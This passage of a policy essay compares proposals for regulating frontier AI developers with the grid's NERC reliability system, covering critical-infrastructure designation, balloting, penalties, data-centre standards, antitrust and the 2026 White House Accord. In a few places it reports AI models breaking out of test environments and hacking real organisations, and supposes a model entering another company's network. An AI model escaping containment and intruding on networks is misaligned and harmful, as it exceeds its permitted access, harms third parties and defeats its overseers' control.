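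Sector regulators can already require the separate interlock, the limited permissions and the fallback without a law on developers. These measures reduce harm whatever the developer does. But sector regulators cannot make a frontier developer disclose a dangerous flaw, even with better sector rules, unless legislators extend their authority beyond the companies they now regulate.

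## Regulating frontier AI developers as a sector of their own

Legislators could regulate the companies that train frontier models as a separate industry, with its own lead agency, standards and inspectors. This agency would ask how a developer tested its model, protected the weights and decided to release it, whereas FERC might ask how a grid operator connected an AI assistant built on that model to its breakers.

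A regulator for developers could ask these questions before the model had any customers, and the answers would be useful to hospitals and banks as well as grid operators. The EU already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but as one part of a law that covers AI in every industry.

The United States could extend two existing systems to developers. One is the federal programme for critical infrastructure, which is mostly voluntary. The other is NERC's mandatory standards, which were originally voluntary.

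### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water and chemicals, and gives each at least one lead agency. A president can add a sector by memorandum, without a new law.

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its paper, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), defines the sector broadly to include the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the factories that make specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the paper's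 co-author Jessica Maksimov favours CISA as lead agency because it already leads eight sectors and is used to working across departments. CISA would have to take on the work despite its recent staff cuts.

Designation would mostly organise the government's own work. The lead agency would coordinate with AI companies and other departments and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what the law allows. Companies in designated sectors can get federal services, often free, such as threat intelligence and help after an attack.

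None of this would oblige a developer to test a model or delay its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation leaves enforceable security standards to Congress. It wants Congress to direct CISA to audit AI data centres and develop the standards with the companies. Designation compels little by itself, as the chemical industry shows. From 2007 a separate programme let the Department of Homeland Security inspect high-risk chemical plants and penalise those with poor security. The inspections stopped when Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, although the industry was still a designated sector.

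The group expects designation itself to create one binding duty, to report incidents under CIRCIA, the 2022 law whose detailed rule is still pending. Even that may take more than a memorandum, because CIRCIA refers to the sectors in a 2013 presidential directive and has CISA decide by rule which companies in those sectors must report.

The duty would also cover attacks on developers better than harm done by their models. If an intruder copied a model's weights, the developer would probably have to report it. But if the developer's own model broke out of a test and entered another company's network, the intrusion would be on that company's network, and the developer might have nothing to report.

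The proposal is therefore mainly a way to protect AI from attackers, which is worth doing because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The group does not present designation as a complete answer, since it had published a separate blueprint for governing frontier development ten days earlier.

Officials have turned down similar requests. In 2024 the government declined to designate the space industry as a sector, partly because space systems were already part of many other sectors. It also declined to designate the bioeconomy, because its risks were not unusual enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing authority covers AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that threats such as poisoned training data have no parallel elsewhere. The argument about unparalleled threats is persuasive, but the objection to a space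 sector applies at least as well to AI, since the group itself presents evidence that AI is now part of government, finance, energy and software.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to be covered eventually, either through a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) makes the narrower complaint that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. A sector limited to data centres would be easier to define, but it would leave out the people who decide how to train and test a model.

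### How the grid's standards became mandatory

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. They agreed on common operating policies, but NERC could not penalise a company that ignored them. After large blackouts in the West in 1996, a federal task force recommended mandatory standards. Bills to create them stalled in Congress for years, often as part of larger energy bills.

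The blackout of August 2003 ended the delay. A US-Canadian task force found that several companies had violated NERC's policies. For example, FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose alarm software had failed, did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, and did not warn its neighbours of the emergency. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

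Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC the next year and approved the first 83 standards in March 2007. They became enforceable that June, almost four years after the 2003 blackout, even though the industry had been following written policies for decades.

Mandatory standards might not have prevented the 2003 blackout, because companies can break binding rules too. But the episode gives reason to doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough for AI. Utilities had written the voluntary policies themselves, agreed with them and stood to lose money in a blackout, yet some did not follow them.

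### Who writes a standard and who can reject it

A NERC standard normally goes through five steps:

1. Somebody submits a request, and NERC's Standards Committee decides whether to accept it.
2. A drafting team, made up largely of industry engineers, writes the standard and publishes it for comment.
3. Companies and other registered voters ballot on it, usually more than once.
4. NERC's board, whose trustees are independent of the industry, adopts it.
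5. FERC approves it or sends it back.

The standard becomes mandatory in the United States on a date that FERC sets when it approves it, as NERC explains.

At least three-quarters of the registered ballot pool must take part, and a standard needs a two-thirds majority to pass. NERC divides the voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. Each segment has about the same weight unless it has very few voters, so 300 generating companies cannot outvote the other segments.

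This design would matter a great deal for AI. If six developers were the only voters, any three of them could block a standard. Suppose instead that developers, business customers and independent researchers formed three segments of equal weight, and that 20% of developers, 90% of customers and 95% of researchers voted for a rule on testing. The rule would pass with an average of just over 68%, despite the developers' opposition.

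Under section 215, FERC cannot rewrite a standard it rejects and must return it to NERC for further work. When FERC reviews a standard, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Congress wanted the people who run the grid to write the technical text. NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada, where authorities would have little reason to accept rules drafted by a US agency.

FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular matter by a deadline. It can also approve a standard while directing NERC to improve it, as it did with the exceptions in Order No. 919. If voters keep rejecting a standard that FERC has ordered, a special rule lets NERC's board call another ballot with a lower threshold. The board first used that rule in 2024, for a standard on keeping wind, solar and battery plants connected during disturbances.

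Under this arrangement, the industry writes the wording of the rules and the government decides whether a rule exists. For frontier AI, people who understand the models would draft the rules. But developers could also write weak tests for themselves, and a regulator with few technical staff might not recognise that the tests were weak.

### Audits and penalties

Companies that own or operate important grid equipment must register with NERC. Its six regional bodies audit the most important operators about every three years and the others according to risk. They also make spot checks, but companies report most known violations themselves. A regional body can propose a penalty, which NERC reviews and files with FERC.

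The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). A single violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost up to about $47.5 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller, and many minor violations end without a penalty once the company has fixed the problem. In 2019 NERC filed an unusually large penalty of $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards.

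Those sums might not deter a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing. A law for developers would probably need penalties that rise with revenue or a power to suspend a model's release.

NERC's independence would be easier to copy. A utility cannot choose its auditor or negotiate the auditor's fee. FERC approves NERC's budget, and the money comes from charges that electricity customers ultimately pay, rather than from a yearly appropriation like CISA's.

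### Data centres as a test of speed

NERC is now extending its system to data centres, including those that train and run AI models, and it has good reason to. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand to leave the grid at 60 points. Each data centre switches to its own power supply to protect its computers, but when a lot of demand disappears at once, generators briefly produce too much power, and voltage and frequency rise. Wilson and colleagues also count more than 25 incidents in Texas, each involving 100 to 450 MW.

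A much larger incident followed on July 22, 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that nearly 3.9 GW of data centre demand, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, switched from the grid to on-site generators after a routine disturbance. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, kept the system stable.

NERC's Standards Committee had already accepted the project on March 18, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan*. In May, NERC issued an alert telling the industry to take certain precautions while the standards were being drafted. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that only companies already registered with NERC had to respond. Data centres did not have to, because NERC had no registration category for them (NERC, 2026).

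On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31. NERC had already planned to meet that date, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC left the substance to NERC, including how large a data centre must be before the standards apply.

Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards passed their final ballot in October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, about eight months after the request was accepted. FERC has not yet approved the standards, so they are not yet binding.

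Eight months is fast for NERC. FERC ordered standards for solar, wind and battery plants in 2023, and NERC filed the second of three batches in November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2026). In August 2026 the Standards Committee discontinued a dozen low- and medium-priority projects, including one from 2017. It plans to reconsider them under a new process for writing standards.

NERC moved quickly partly by postponing the hardest requirement. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes the three draft standards. The first covers the studies and modelling data needed to connect a data centre. The second covers operating data, communications and Operating Instructions, and the third covers coordination of protective equipment and recording of disturbances. A requirement to stay connected during a disturbance was still only a proposed request in September. Rather than wait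 for it, PJM filed its own proposal with FERC on November 16.

The standards also became narrower. In April NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). By August it had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions*. The October version kept those figures, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The 1,500 MW lost in Virginia averages 25 MW per point. Several points may belong to one site, but some of that demand could well have come from sites that the new thresholds would exclude.

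These standards govern how a building draws power. NERC's definition of a covered site mentions AI training only to identify the kind of building covered. A 300 MW site that trains a frontier model would have the same duties as a 300 MW site that mines cryptocurrency, and a developer could train a dangerous model at a compliant site.

The AI developer might not be a registered company. NERC split the registration between a site's owner and its operator, but the tenant that controls the AI workload can be a third company. If the tenant's training run made demand swing by 100 MW every few seconds, the registered operator, not the tenant, would have to deal with NERC.

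The episode does show that an industry-drafted system can produce rules within a year. But NERC started with a statute, a staff, a balloting process and a FERC deadline, and a body for AI developers would need all of these first.

Eight months is also too long to wait when a company plans to release a dangerous model next week. In a grid emergency, a reliability coordinator can order a company to cut demand immediately, without waiting for a new standard, and the company must normally obey. AI developers have no equivalent coordinator, and a standards body alone would not provide one.

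### How closely developers resemble utilities

NERC works partly because of conditions that existed on the grid before Congress acted. If those conditions don't exist among AI developers, copying NERC's procedures may not produce the same results.

Utilities have a direct interest in each other's competence, because a failure at one can spread through the wires to the rest within minutes. AI developers have a weaker interest in each other's competence. A disaster with one company's model could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them, but a rival's mistake can also send customers their way. Most utilities that own power lines have a local monopoly and can recover the cost of compliance through regulated prices, while a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose business to one that does not. These differences make voluntary cooperation harder for developers than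 it was for utilities, and strengthen the case for rules that bind all developers.

Grid failures are also much easier to measure than AI failures. PJM could report how many gigawatts left its system on July 22 and when. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that after several companies found in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked real organisations, many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. A regulator cannot tell whether its rules are working if the companies do not know how often their systems fail. Mandatory incident reporting would help, but it would miss failures that nobody notices.

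The engineering is also less settled for AI than for the power grid. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found overgrown trees, broken alarm software and poorly trained operators. Engineers knew how to fix all three, so NERC could write rules such as a minimum distance between trees and power lines. AI developers know how to restrict access to model weights and disconnect a test computer from the internet, but not how to train a model that will reliably behave well in situations nobody has tested.

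An AI standards body could start with what engineers understand and require strong protection for model weights, prompt reports of serious incidents and a named executive responsible for each release. For the rest, it would have to prescribe a process, such as writing down the evidence that a model is safe and having outsiders examine it. Such a process is useful, but a company can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

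The membership condition has the most mixed result. NERC has to oversee more than 1,800 companies, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a regulator of six or seven developers could station them at each developer.

But model training, unlike a transmission line, can move to another country. A US body could also do little about open-weight models, including those from China.

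Defining which developers belong to the sector is also harder. A 50 MW data centre will disturb the grid about as much in 2030 as it does today, but a threshold for AI models goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a law covers models that took more than 8 × 10^26 calculations to train, and training methods become twice as efficient each year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold using 10^26 calculations and fall outside the law. The regulator would need the power to revise the threshold often or to define members by what their models can do.

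### Cooperation and antitrust law

Companies that write common standards have to talk to their competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026).

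The subscribers may well lose, because they have to prove an agreement and similar public statements are usually not enough. US courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so even a weak suit gives lawyers a reason to keep safety staff out of meetings with rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

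How much legal protection the companies need depends on what they want to agree on. If five developers adopt a common form for reporting incidents, customers lose nothing, and guidance would probably be enough. If they agree not to release a stronger model for six months, they are restricting supply, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. They would then need much firmer legal protection, even if their reasons were good.

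Section 215 contains no express antitrust exemption, but its structure gives electricity companies most of their protection from antitrust law. Congress authorised NERC to develop standards, a wide range of parties can vote on them, and no standard becomes mandatory in the United States until FERC approves it. NERC still has guidelines against discussing matters such as prices at its meetings. A similar structure could let AI developers propose a pause or a testing requirement and leave a public agency to decide whether to impose it.

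Public approval also guards against a standards body that serves its largest members. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a private fire-safety association and had them vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this was not immune from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly write security rules that no small company or open-weight developer could afford to meet. Even a regulator with no power to rewrite such a rule could return it to the standards body.

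### The White House Accord and the October guidance

The federal government's main voluntary measure for developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026).

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

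The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. Until the standards arrive, each auditor may have to work from its client's own policies, so two companies could both pass while doing quite different things. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditing had the same problem, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord does not appear to provide for anything similar.

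In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre published cybersecurity guidance for frontier developers in response to the summer's incidents. It mainly covers how companies secure the environments where they test models. The agencies also encourage developers to work with independent auditors, to decide in advance when to shut down a test, and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing such tests.

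The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify who the accord's auditors should be, but it could give them something concrete to check against. Critics quoted in Washington's debate over the incidents think developers depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR, and should use established security companies. A good audit would probably need both, because security companies know more about intrusions, while METR and its peers know more about how models behave.

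The table compares these measures with NERC and with the proposed designation.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Penalty for ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC before 2005 | Utilities, through NERC | NERC, without power to punish | None under federal law |
| NERC now | Industry teams, subject to a ballot and FERC's approval | Regional bodies, NERC and FERC | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day |
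| Designation of AI as critical infrastructure | The lead agency, working with industry | No inspectors unless Congress provides them | None, apart from any duty to report incidents |
| White House Accord | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire | No fixed penalty |
| October 2026 guidance | CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department centre | Nobody | None |

A promise under the accord could still have some legal force. If a company falsely told the public that it had an outside auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. But the commission could not use that power against a developer that never signed or one that openly withdrew.

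The accord most resembles NERC before 2005, except that it has outside auditors from the start. Justice, in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, argues against relying solely on voluntary corporate measures to protect AI, and the grid's history supports that view. It also suggests that voluntary work need not be wasted, because NERC already had a rulebook and people who knew how to apply it when Congress made grid standards mandatory. The January standards could serve the same purpose for AI if they are specific enough for an auditor to find a company in breach.
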